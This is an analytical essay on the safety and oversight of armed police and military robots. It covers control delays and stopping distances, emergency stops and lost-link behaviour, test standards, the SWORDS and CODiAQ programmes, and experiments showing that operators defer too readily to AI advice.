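Faults are most dangerous when the operator doesn't notice them. The operator in Lubbock could hardly have missed the sheet that the man threw over the robot, but frozen video is harder to spot because an empty corridor looks the same whether the picture is live or ten seconds old. A running clock on the image would show that the video had stopped, but the operator could still miss a person standing just outside the frame.

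Inside buildings, the radio link is often the weakest part. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010) explains that concrete, stone and steel weaken the signals so much that in a city the operator has to be within a few dozen yards of the robot. Shay, an American army officer, was writing about military robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and newer radios may do better. But the one-kilometre range on L3Harris's data sheet assumes a clear line of sight, which a basement doesn't offer. The need to be so close slightly weakens the argument that an operator can't claim self-defence, since someone a few dozen yards from a rifleman may still be in danger.

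Some robots can partly make up for a slow operator. Shay gives the example of one that stops by itself four inches from a wall, even if the operator is still driving it forward. This works because a simple sensor can measure the distance to a wall. No sensor can detect a surrender as simply, so the operator has to notice it herself through the same delayed picture.

An attacker might jam an armed robot's control link or take over the robot, so it needs a way to reject commands that don't come from its operator.

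### How far a robot travels before it stops

Suppose a ground robot is moving at 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk, when a child steps into the corridor ahead of it. The robot keeps moving while the video reaches the screen, while the operator reacts and while her command travels back. Only then does it brake. The total distance is:

*d* = *v*(video delay + reaction time + command delay) + *v*²/2*a*

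Here *v* is the robot's speed and *a* is the rate at which it slows down. With delays of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.1 seconds and braking at 3.2 m/s², the robot travels 2.24 metres before it starts to brake and 0.4 metres afterwards, or about 2.6 metres in all.

Most of the stopping distance comes from the operator's one-second reaction, and an officer who is also talking to a negotiator may well need longer. A radio link with no delay would save about 0.6 metres. Better brakes would hardly help, because braking takes up so little of the distance. The simplest improvement is to drive more slowly. Halving the speed cuts the total to about 1.2 metres.

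If the link fails at that moment, the operator's command never arrives. The robot has to detect the loss itself, and designers usually make it wait for a set time before braking in case the signal comes back. With a three-second wait, it would travel 4.8 metres before braking and 5.2 metres in all, enough to cross most living rooms. A half-second wait would reduce the total to 1.2 metres, but the robot would then halt at every brief loss of signal, which could make it almost useless in a concrete building. Officers might reasonably ask for a longer wait, which would make the robot more dangerous.

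When an operator controls a robot from another continent by satellite, the signal takes about a quarter of a second each way. Shay calculates that a robot moving at three feet a second would therefore travel 18 inches before it could stop, even if the operator decided instantly.

Speed matters much more for drones. Campus Guardian Angel's school drones can ram an attacker at 60 mph. With the delays assumed above, a drone at that speed would fly nearly 38 metres before it began to respond. Even if a racing pilot reacted in a quarter of a second, the drone would fly about 17 metres, which is longer than most classrooms. The company's real delays may be shorter, and schools would benefit from asking what they are.

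The delays affect shooting as well as driving, and an override cannot undo a shot the way it can correct a robot's course. With the same figures, anything that happens in the last 1.4 seconds before a shot comes too late to change the operator's decision. A hostage running at 3 metres a second could cover 4.2 metres in that time and enter the line of fire.

### What each override can and can't do

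An emergency stop halts a robot that is doing something its operator doesn't want, whether because of a fault or their own mistake. Two international standards, ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1, describe how emergency stops on machinery should work. The stop must take priority over everything else the machine is doing, and resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine. The stop may cut power to the motors at once, or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power. On a staircase, a tracked robot that suddenly loses power may slide back down and a four-legged one may collapse, so a controlled halt is usually safer if the controls still work.

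A stop button on the robot's body is of little use when a gunman is standing next to the robot, so the operator needs one on her controller. If that button relies on the same radio as the steering, both can fail together. Stopping can also be the wrong response. In Lubbock, halting the robot on top of the man would have left him pinned, when he needed it to back off. Stopping the motors also doesn't make a weapon safe unless the same button prevents it from firing.

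Lost-link behaviour is what a robot does when nobody can communicate with it. It usually halts, hovers in place if it is a drone, or returns to its starting point. A robot that halts stays within the suspect's reach, along with any weapon it is carrying. A hovering drone will have to land when its battery runs down. A robot that returns keeps moving while nobody can control it, and it may meet a closed door or an officer who has moved into its path. If it is carrying explosives, it also brings them back to the people who sent it.

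It is better to have separate rules for the robot's movement and its weapon. Whatever the robot does after losing contact, the weapon should become unable to fire. Designers also have to decide what counts as losing contact. If the robot disarms itself only when it loses both video and commands, an operator whose video has failed could still fire without seeing anything.

Requiring an operator to arm a weapon with one control and fire it with another helps protect against accidental presses and some electrical faults. A department could have a commander do the arming, so that the operator couldn't fire without authorisation. But two steps don't prevent a deliberate decision based on bad information, and automation bias can lead the operator to take the second step without much thought. An operator might also arm the weapon at the front door to save time and leave it armed for hours. Disarming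 it automatically after a minute would prevent this, but the weapon might then be unready when someone's life depended on it.

Two safeguards give much less protection if they share a part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 10,000 uses. But if both depend on a radio that fails once in 200 uses, they will fail together at least that often.

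Locks on what a robot may carry are meant to stop a buyer from arming an unarmed model, but software that rejects unapproved attachments can't detect a weapon that has its own battery and trigger. A lock would be even less useful on a bomb-disposal robot like the one in Dallas, because carrying explosives is part of its job. A weight limit wouldn't help much, since a rifle can weigh less than the sensors police want the robot to carry.

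Area limits, or geofences, keep a robot inside preset boundaries. They help when an operator gets lost or navigation software chooses a bad route. Satellite positioning works poorly indoors, so a boundary around one flat may be hard to enforce. A bullet can still go through a thin wall and kill a neighbour outside the boundary, so an armed robot would also need limits on the directions it can shoot in, and these would have to change every time it moved.

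After someone is harmed, an event log can help investigators work out whether a person, the radio link or the robot was the cause. The log should include every command, the state of the link and weapon, and the video as it appeared on the operator's screen, including delays and frozen frames. The robot's own recording may be much clearer than what the operator saw, and a jury that saw only that recording might judge the operator too harshly. Even a complete log can't show why the operator fired, and it won't include an order received over a separate police radio. The department should also store a copy away from the robot, in case a suspect destroys the machine, and let an outside investigator read the log.

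### Tests and safety standards

NIST, the US government's measurement institute, leads the development of tests for response robots, which police, fire and bomb-disposal teams use. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes the tests. NIST counts more than 50 test methods for remotely operated machines on the ground, in the air and at sea, and testers have set them up at dozens of sites around the world. *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (Jacoff, 2022) lists 39 for ground robots, including tests of how much detail the camera shows, how well people can understand speech over the audio link, and how far the radio reaches.

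ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Radio Communications Line-of-Sight Range* (2021) measures the greatest line-of-sight range at which an operator can still steer a robot in every direction, control its speed, stop it precisely and see fine detail. The operator has to complete driving and vision tasks, so the test shows how delay and lost signals affect those tasks. This is more useful than a maker's claim that the radio reaches a kilometre, because a robot may still receive commands at a range where its operator can no longer stop it accurately.

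Jacoff also lists a test for the delay in video and control, which is an input to the stopping-distance formula. That test was still a draft in 2022, though ASTM may have finished it since. Buyers can learn a good deal from NIST's private assessments of particular robots, which typically use more than 20 of the methods. NIST also holds test events that are more public, partly to "cut through the inevitable marketing".

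These tests work well for comparing unarmed robots, but an armed robot would need others as well. An operator who can read small symbols on a test chart may still be unable to tell a phone from a pistol in a smoky room. Rare faults are also hard to find by testing. If testers press an emergency stop 300 times and it works every time, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, and that estimate applies only to the conditions they tested.

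The Department of Homeland Security has tested Cerberus, the modified Spot that ICE bought, in a less standardised way. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Evaluates MANET Systems and Unmanned Ground Vehicles* describes an assessment that ICE tactical teams hosted in El Paso, Texas. Responders used the robot to deliver medical supplies inside a multi-storey building and to carry sensors into potentially hazardous places. They also explored how to transport it by helicopter. These are sensible tests of whether an unarmed robot is useful, but the reported scenarios did not include a failed link or an emergency stop, which would be among the first things to test if anyone proposed arming it.

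The European Union's general law on machine safety covers some police robots but not others. *Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". A bomb-disposal robot designed for police therefore probably falls outside the Regulation. An ordinary Spot should fall within it even if police buy one, because the exclusion depends on what the maker designed the machine for.

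The exclusion matters because these rules would otherwise require basic overrides. Under the older directive, for example, a wireless machine must stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals. The case is harder if a police force buys a Spot and has a gun fitted to it. The original robot was a general-purpose machine, but the armed one is arguably a new machine built for police, so adding a weapon might take it outside the safety rules. The force could avoid this by requiring the civilian standards in its purchase contract.

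### SWORDS in Iraq

SWORDS was an armed version of the Talon, an unarmed tracked robot that soldiers used for bomb disposal and for looking inside buildings. It carried a light machine gun, which a soldier controlled from a terminal. In January 2005 the US Army was preparing to send 18 to Iraq that spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Only three went, and they did not arrive until the summer of 2007.

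Once the armed robots were in Iraq, commanders didn't trust them enough to send them on combat missions. Magnuson reports in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that they stayed in fixed positions behind sandbags for safety reasons. Robert Quinn, an executive at their maker, Foster-Miller, wondered why anyone would use a mobile robot that way when a tripod would do. Shay quotes an army official as saying that soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not fired the robots' guns in combat.

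Accounts differ on what went wrong. Kevin Fahey, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programmes, told a robotics conference in 2008 that the turret had moved without a command. He said the gun never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed a rushed programme that left too little time for thorough engineering.

Foster-Miller's spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, called the story "an urban legend" in Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008). She acknowledged three uncommanded movements but said they had all happened before the robot passed a safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another, so the company added backup wiring and stronger joints. The third happened during a test on a 45-degree slope. After two and a half hours the motor began to overheat, so the robot shut it off and slid downhill.

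Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson's column *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* gave a third version, in which the chassis of one robot moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. This is hard to reconcile with Black's dates, and Fahey described a different part of the robot moving. Black had a reason to place the faults before the certification, since that would mean the company had already fixed them. The column, written years later, may also have confused some details. In all three accounts, something moved without a command, and none describes an accidental shot.

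The slope test is the most useful part of this case for override designers. Shutting off an overheating motor is a normal safety measure, but on the slope the motor was also holding the robot in place. Testers who checked the shutdown only on level ground would have concluded that it worked.

The sandbags were a crude way to limit where the robot could go. They would have stopped the chassis from driving off by itself, but if Fahey was right about the turret, the gun could presumably still turn, which was the more dangerous fault. The soldiers nearby were protected from that fault because turning the gun and firing it were separate actions.

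The Army had approved 80 more robots but never bought them. Distrust may explain part of this, but according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007), a spokesman blamed limited funding in August 2007, months before Fahey spoke publicly about the faults. Quinn also said that soldiers could not work out how to use armed robots safely until they had enough of them to train with, while the Army was reluctant to buy more until it knew how to use them. Police would face the same difficulty.

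### CODiAQ and its safety release

CODiAQ (Controller Operated Direct Action Quadruped) is a newer armed robot. Skyborne Technologies, an American and Australian company, fits weapons to a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, whose machine appeared in public with a rifle in 2021. The weapons fire 40 mm rounds or 12-gauge shotgun rounds and are meant for breaching as well as shooting at targets, according to Skyborne Technologies (2025). One person operates the robot with a handheld controller. The robot moves autonomously, and its software helps recognise targets.

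In May 2026 the company announced that CODiAQ had received a Limited Safety Release, which allows the US military to begin operational tests and what it calls combat evaluations. The contract is worth $6.5 million and covers 14 robots, 28 weapon modules and two years of support. The robots are for American special operations units and one unnamed foreign ally (Skyborne Technologies, 2026). *Armed robotic quadruped to undergo special operations evaluations* (Taylor, 2026) repeats these details from the company's announcement, so it does not independently confirm them.

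Skyborne says that Army testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland validated "key system safety requirements", but it doesn't say which ones. Michael Trexler, the government's programme manager, said in the same announcement that the evaluations would emphasise system safety, operator control and risk management. Neither he nor the company described an emergency stop, what the robot does if it loses its control link, or separate steps for arming and firing. The robot probably has some of these safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how they work or whether the Army tested them together.

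*ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation* (Sumpter, 2025) describes the Army's general process for safety releases. Units receive a release when soldiers are going to try equipment that the Army has not yet approved for general service. Evaluators identify hazards, use tests or analysis to check the protective measures, and work out how much risk remains. A release used to apply to one unit, in one place, until a set date. The Army has since removed some of the restrictive wording and dropped the requirement for a release in some cases. Evaluators now report the risk of each hazard with and without the protective measures, and the unit's commander decides how to manage it.

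The checks can also be quick. In April 2026 the same Army command took five days to issue a safety confirmation for a system that shoots down drones (Harris, 2026, *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS*). None of this shows that the Army rushed CODiAQ, whose tests may have been long and demanding. But a release informs a commander about risks and does not guarantee that the robot is safe. Sumpter also describes the release's purpose mainly as protecting soldiers. A robot could be safe for its operator and still not show her enough to identify the person she is about to shoot.

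It is also unclear how much of the shooting the operator controls. Skyborne says CODiAQ has "operator in the loop control", which would normally mean that a person fires every shot. It also says the targeting software allows "human supervised employment" in line with the Pentagon's autonomy policies, which presumably include Directive 3000.09. Both descriptions would fit a robot that walks by itself and suggests targets while a person pulls the trigger. They might also fit one that does more by itself while a person watches. The company could clarify this by saying which steps the operator has to take before each shot.

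Skyborne says people can learn to operate CODiAQ in a few days and promotes this as an advantage. That may be enough time to learn the controller, but San Francisco's robot operators take a six-week course.

Trexler expected soldiers to receive the robots and begin live-fire training in October 2026. Neither the Army nor Skyborne appears to have published results. Good results would be encouraging but would not rule out a fault like the ones in SWORDS. For example, if all 14 robots ran for 100 hours each without an uncommanded movement, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 470 hours, by the rule of three.

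Skyborne says it supplies law enforcement as well as the military, but it has not announced a police customer for CODiAQ. A police force that wanted one should not treat the Army's release as sufficient, because soldiers and police face different decisions. The force would need to find out whether an operator can recognise on screen that someone is surrendering, and whether she can still stop the robot from firing then.

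## Experiments and surveys on operators, supervisors and the public

The operator of an armed robot could mistake a phone for a pistol even with a clear picture, a reliable radio and a working stop button. Rules that keep a person in control are based on the assumption that the person will notice most mistakes, including the software's. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption, though more often on students, cadets and members of the public than on police.

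### Judging from a picture

An operator can correct a machine only if she can identify things reasonably well without it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had a guide to the features that distinguished the two. In five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and feedback after each answer, they got an average of 2.65 right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

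*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, got 77% right in the practice rounds. Members of the public of about the same age who had also been to university got 52% in the same rounds. Some of the public participants probably weren't trying hard, since a mistake had no consequences for them.

These scores don't show how often a police operator would confuse a phone with a pistol. An operator sees moving video and can drive the robot to a better angle, but the room may be dark and the suspect may be hiding his hands. A department could measure this for its own operators by showing them recorded robot video of people holding phones, tools and guns. It should count both missed guns and harmless objects mistaken for guns, and compare the results with those of officers who watched the same scenes from the doorway.

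Software can label doorways, people and other things on the video or a map. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025) reports that most of the emergency workers surveyed were willing to trust and use robots and had a positive view of this kind of information. These attitudes would make labels easier to introduce, but could also make people less likely to check whether a label is right.

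### Following a machine's advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people at a university and one with 423 people online. In each trial, participants saw eight pictures of places, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had had, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

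The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72% before they heard from the robot to 54% after it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They never found out whether an answer was right, so they had no direct way to discover that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than they were, and deferring to a better judge is usually sensible. But they deferred to it in most disagreements about whether to kill someone, even though it had told them that it could make mistakes.

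Holbrook and colleagues didn't include a human adviser, so their results can't show whether people trust machines too much or defer to any second opinion. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) compared robot and human advisers in *Robots in the moral loop*. They had 62 US military cadets work with one or the other for three months, then gave them a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of the cadets with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

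Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Still, the similarity between the two groups suggests that the problem is not limited to machines. An officer who calls out "gun" over the radio may influence an operator as much as a red box on her screen does. Software differs mainly in scale, because the same fault can mislead operators in every department that buys the software.

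The main part of the aircraft experiment also tested advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft, then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. If that is right, a few days of training might make police operators more likely to defer to software than no training at all. However, the differences are small, and changing an answer was often right, because the experimenters chose at random whether the advice was correct.

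Kahn and colleagues looked at wrong advice separately, comparing 236 cadets who took the test in May 2025 with 702 young members of the public from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates are far lower than those from the drone-strike simulations, partly because they count all trials, including those with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in about 8% of trials and the public in about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

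Those figures still include trials in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, so participants had no reason to change it. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer roughly one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and the public about one time in three. These rough estimates are fairer to compare with the 58% and 67% in the drone-strike simulations.

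Kahn and colleagues think the cadets may have done well because of their military education, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets are also a selected group, they took the test three years after the public did, and only 45% of those invited completed it. Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference, because background in AI did not predict errors once the researchers controlled for group.

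Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but much of this apparent distrust may just be people keeping an answer that the AI had agreed with. The researchers seem to have included trials in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes about 1,580 trials with advice. The analysis has 1,592, so it can't have been limited to trials where the AI disagreed with the first answer.

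The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement, which it would be if the description were reliable, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A police department that repeats a vendor's claims about testing to its operators could therefore make them trust the software more even if it is no better.

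### One operator and several robots

Departments may want one officer to supervise several robots, since staff are expensive. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes a simulation in which each participant steered four drones with a joystick while checking images from the drones for threats. Participants could view the steering display or the images, but not both at once. Software alerted them to threats but sometimes made mistakes. The study examined how trust in the drones changed, so it does not show how much worse people do with four drones than with one.

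The number of video feeds matters because an operator who divides her attention equally among four leaves each one unwatched for three-quarters of the time. In a ten-minute search of a house, each robot's feed would go unwatched for seven and a half minutes, and a man can raise his hands or pick up a gun in a second or two. Software could alert her to the feed that needs attention, but she would probably miss whatever the software missed.

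Psychologists call it an error of omission when someone fails to act because a machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues point out that the experiment with cadets could not measure such errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Their results may therefore be weak evidence about an operator with four robots, who would often be waiting for an alert. Mithril Defense, which sells armed drones to schools, instead assigns several people to one attack. That level of staffing is easier to afford for a rare emergency than for a nightly patrol.

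### When most alarms are false

Suppose a police robot scans a crowd in which one person in 1,000 is armed. Its software detects 95% of armed people and raises a false alarm for 5% of unarmed people, which sounds accurate. In a crowd of 10,000, it would detect 9.5 of the ten armed people on average and raise about 500 false alarms. Only about 1.9% of its alarms would be right:

0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

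The operator would have to reject about 53 of every 54 alarms. Even if she accepted only one false alarm in ten and never rejected a correct one, she would treat about 50 unarmed people as armed, along with the nine or ten who really were. Most of the people she identified as armed would actually be armed only if she accepted fewer than 1.9% of the false alarms. She would also have to stay alert for a real alarm after dismissing dozens of false ones.

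The result depends heavily on how many people are armed in the first place. The table uses the same detector in different settings.

| Setting | Share of people or places with a threat | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Building with 20 people, one of them armed | 1 in 20 | 50% |
| Flat with a gunman and a hostage | 1 in 2 | 95% |
| Typical laboratory task | 23 in 40 | 96% |

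The last row comes from *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), in which participants searched 40 simulated sites with help from a drone, and 23 of the sites contained threats. Researchers include so many threats because a study with one in 1,000 would take far too long. But an operator who learned to trust a detector when threats were this common would trust it far too much in a crowd, where threats are much rarer.

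Software like this is more useful in a siege than on patrol, because in a siege police already know that someone is armed. Even then, an alarm doesn't show that force is necessary, since the gunman may be surrendering. In a crowd, a department could reasonably use an alarm to point a camera at someone, but it should not let an alarm start the steps for arming a weapon. Better software would help, but for half the alarms in the crowd to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

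### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments deal with unreliable software by requiring a person to check it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, a phrase close to the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want over weapons.

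Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He cites a trial of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong. Green also cites studies of American judges, who often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, but usually in ways he considers harmful, such as detaining more people.

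His second objection is that requiring a human check makes bad software easier to adopt. A police chief can tell the public that an officer makes the final decision, then blame that officer when something goes wrong. After the Detroit arrest, the city's police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed sloppy detective work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so its matches were not much more reliable than the alarms in the crowd. An officer who shot someone on a robot's advice could be blamed in the same way, even though somebody else chose the detector, the camera and the number of robots she had to watch.

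This argument has little bearing on an ordinary bomb-disposal robot, which makes no decisions for its operator to check. The argument becomes relevant when software suggests who is armed or whom to shoot. Even then, people may do better than Green's examples imply. Judges have to predict what a defendant will do months later, which people find very hard, but an operator with a clear view may be better than software at recognising a phone. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

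The usual replies to Green are better training, a better interface or more time. The cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the public, which is encouraging for training. But they still followed the AI in about 8% of trials where its advice was wrong, and earlier research that Green cites found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. For a robot with a gun, the remaining errors would be too many unless something else prevented them from leading to a shot.

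Interface designers often suggest that software explain its advice. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) similarly reports that one group of participants switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases when it was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of cases when they were right and it was wrong. The explanations persuaded these participants but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

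Another suggestion is to make people give their own answer before they see the machine's. Green considers this promising, and it has improved decisions in some studies. But it isn't enough, because participants in both the drone-strike and aircraft experiments answered first and many still deferred to the machine. Holbrook and colleagues propose showing advice only when someone asks for it, which might suit a detector that marks guns but wouldn't help an operator watching another robot's video.

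More time helps only if operators can use it to get new information. Participants in the drone-strike simulations could take as long as they liked over each target, but they could not look for the symbol again once it had disappeared. Police in a siege can often get another view by moving the robot, sending in a second camera, or asking the suspect to put his hands where the operator can see them. A rule requiring a second view before any use of force would therefore probably help more than one requiring a 30-second pause.

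Green accepts that training and design may improve oversight but doubts they can fix it. He wants agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human check works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had democratic approval. California's AB 481 already requires such approval for police robots, but not evidence about operators. A council could still ask for that evidence. For example, if a department said an officer would confirm every alarm, the council could ask how many false alarms its officers had accepted in tests.

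### Distance and the use of force

In the drone-strike simulations, participants were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, even though no one could be hurt and the robot's advice was equally unreliable in both directions. This shows that people at a screen can be reluctant to kill. The simulations can't show whether distance makes people readier to use force, because every participant was equally far from the imaginary targets.

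The best-known experiments that did vary distance date from the 1960s, when the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 65% continued to the maximum. This fell to 40% when he was in the same room and to 30% when the participant had to press the victim's hand onto the shock plate. These results support the concern that using force remotely makes people more willing to hurt others.

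Milgram's participants were never in danger themselves, but a robot both puts the officer farther from the suspect and makes her safer. These changes may have opposite effects, so an experiment would need to separate them. For example, some officers could face an actor in a doorway while others watch him on video. Within each group, the actor would be able to fire harmless training rounds at some officers but not others.

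Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If 20% of officers used force when they were in the room and 30% did so through a robot, researchers would need about 290 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also record how long officers wait before using force, because officers with a robot might resort to force just as often but later, after more attempts to negotiate.

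### From students and soldiers to police

Police operators could perform better or worse in a standoff than participants did in these experiments. They know more about the incident than a participant who sees a picture for less than a second, and they can ask colleagues. But they may be tired, frightened for a hostage, or under pressure from a commander. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not especially stressful and did not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies with soldiers, police and medics.

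Soldiers are more like police than students are in some respects, because they train to work under orders and with weapons. However, the cadets in the aircraft experiment only had to identify a target, while police must also judge whether anyone is in immediate danger. Military drone crews are used to watching people through cameras, but they too work under the looser rules of war.

The London trial is therefore the most relevant evidence, because it involved police officers checking real alarms. But the officers were deciding whether to stop someone in the street, and they could correct a mistake by asking for identification. Officers might check more carefully before shooting, or they might feel they had no time to check.

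### What officers and the public think

*Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,194 Chinese police officers. The officers watched one video of a humanoid "service robot" for public relations and community work, and another of a "crime-fighting robot" for surveillance, intelligence and investigations. They preferred the crime-fighting robot. Officers with more AI training, and those more confident in their own authority, were more supportive of police robots. Training may make officers more favourable, or officers who already favour robots may be more likely to sign up for it.

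The officers' preference suggests that police may push robots towards enforcement if they have a choice, which would be an early step in function creep. Neither robot was armed, however, so the officers were not endorsing robot weapons. Officers in a country with elected sheriffs and frequent lawsuits might answer differently.

Polls on armed police robots are harder to find than polls on military weapons. An American poll by the Monmouth University Polling Institute found that 52% would support using armed drones in hostage situations, while 44% would support using them to patrol the borders. The poll appears to date from about 2013, before the Dallas killing, so it is a poor guide to current opinion. Still, more people accepted a weapon for a specific emergency than for routine patrols, much as San Francisco's police later asked for deadly robots only in extreme cases.

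More recent surveys are about war. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts and 39% supported it. Opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. If people reason the same way about crime, Joh may be right that a ban on armed police robots would not last once criminals had armed robots.

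*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compares public support for six military uses of AI in nine countries. In every country, people on average supported the three non-lethal uses more than the three lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, they most supported AI that only advises, then AI with a human in the loop, and least supported fully autonomous killing. Average support for autonomous killing was slightly below the midpoint of the scale in the United Kingdom and at or above it in the other eight countries.

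Promising human supervision therefore seems to make lethal machines more acceptable to the public, as Green's second objection would predict. People may be right to want supervision, but the promise reassures them whether or not the supervisor can do the job. Survey respondents cannot know how many robots the supervisor is watching or how many of the robots' alarms are false.

Support also depends on who the target is. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that many American experiments describe the targets as terrorists, which may artificially raise approval. The same problem would affect any poll about counter-terrorism robots that tells respondents the target is a terrorist, because police may still be trying to establish that when they decide whether to use the robot.

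National averages can also hide the views of the people most likely to encounter police robots. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) describes largely negative reactions to police robots in several American communities, where residents complained about the cost, the possible danger and having no say. Critics called one robot "another danger for Black & Latino residents". The paper also cites a study in which women were less receptive than men to patrol robots.

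A useful poll would ask about particular acts, such as whether police should be allowed to use a robot to send tear gas into a flat where a gunman is alone, and whether they should be allowed to use one to kill him with a bomb if he is shooting at neighbours. Half the sample could read that an officer approves each use of force. The other half could also read how often officers in tests had approved a false alarm.
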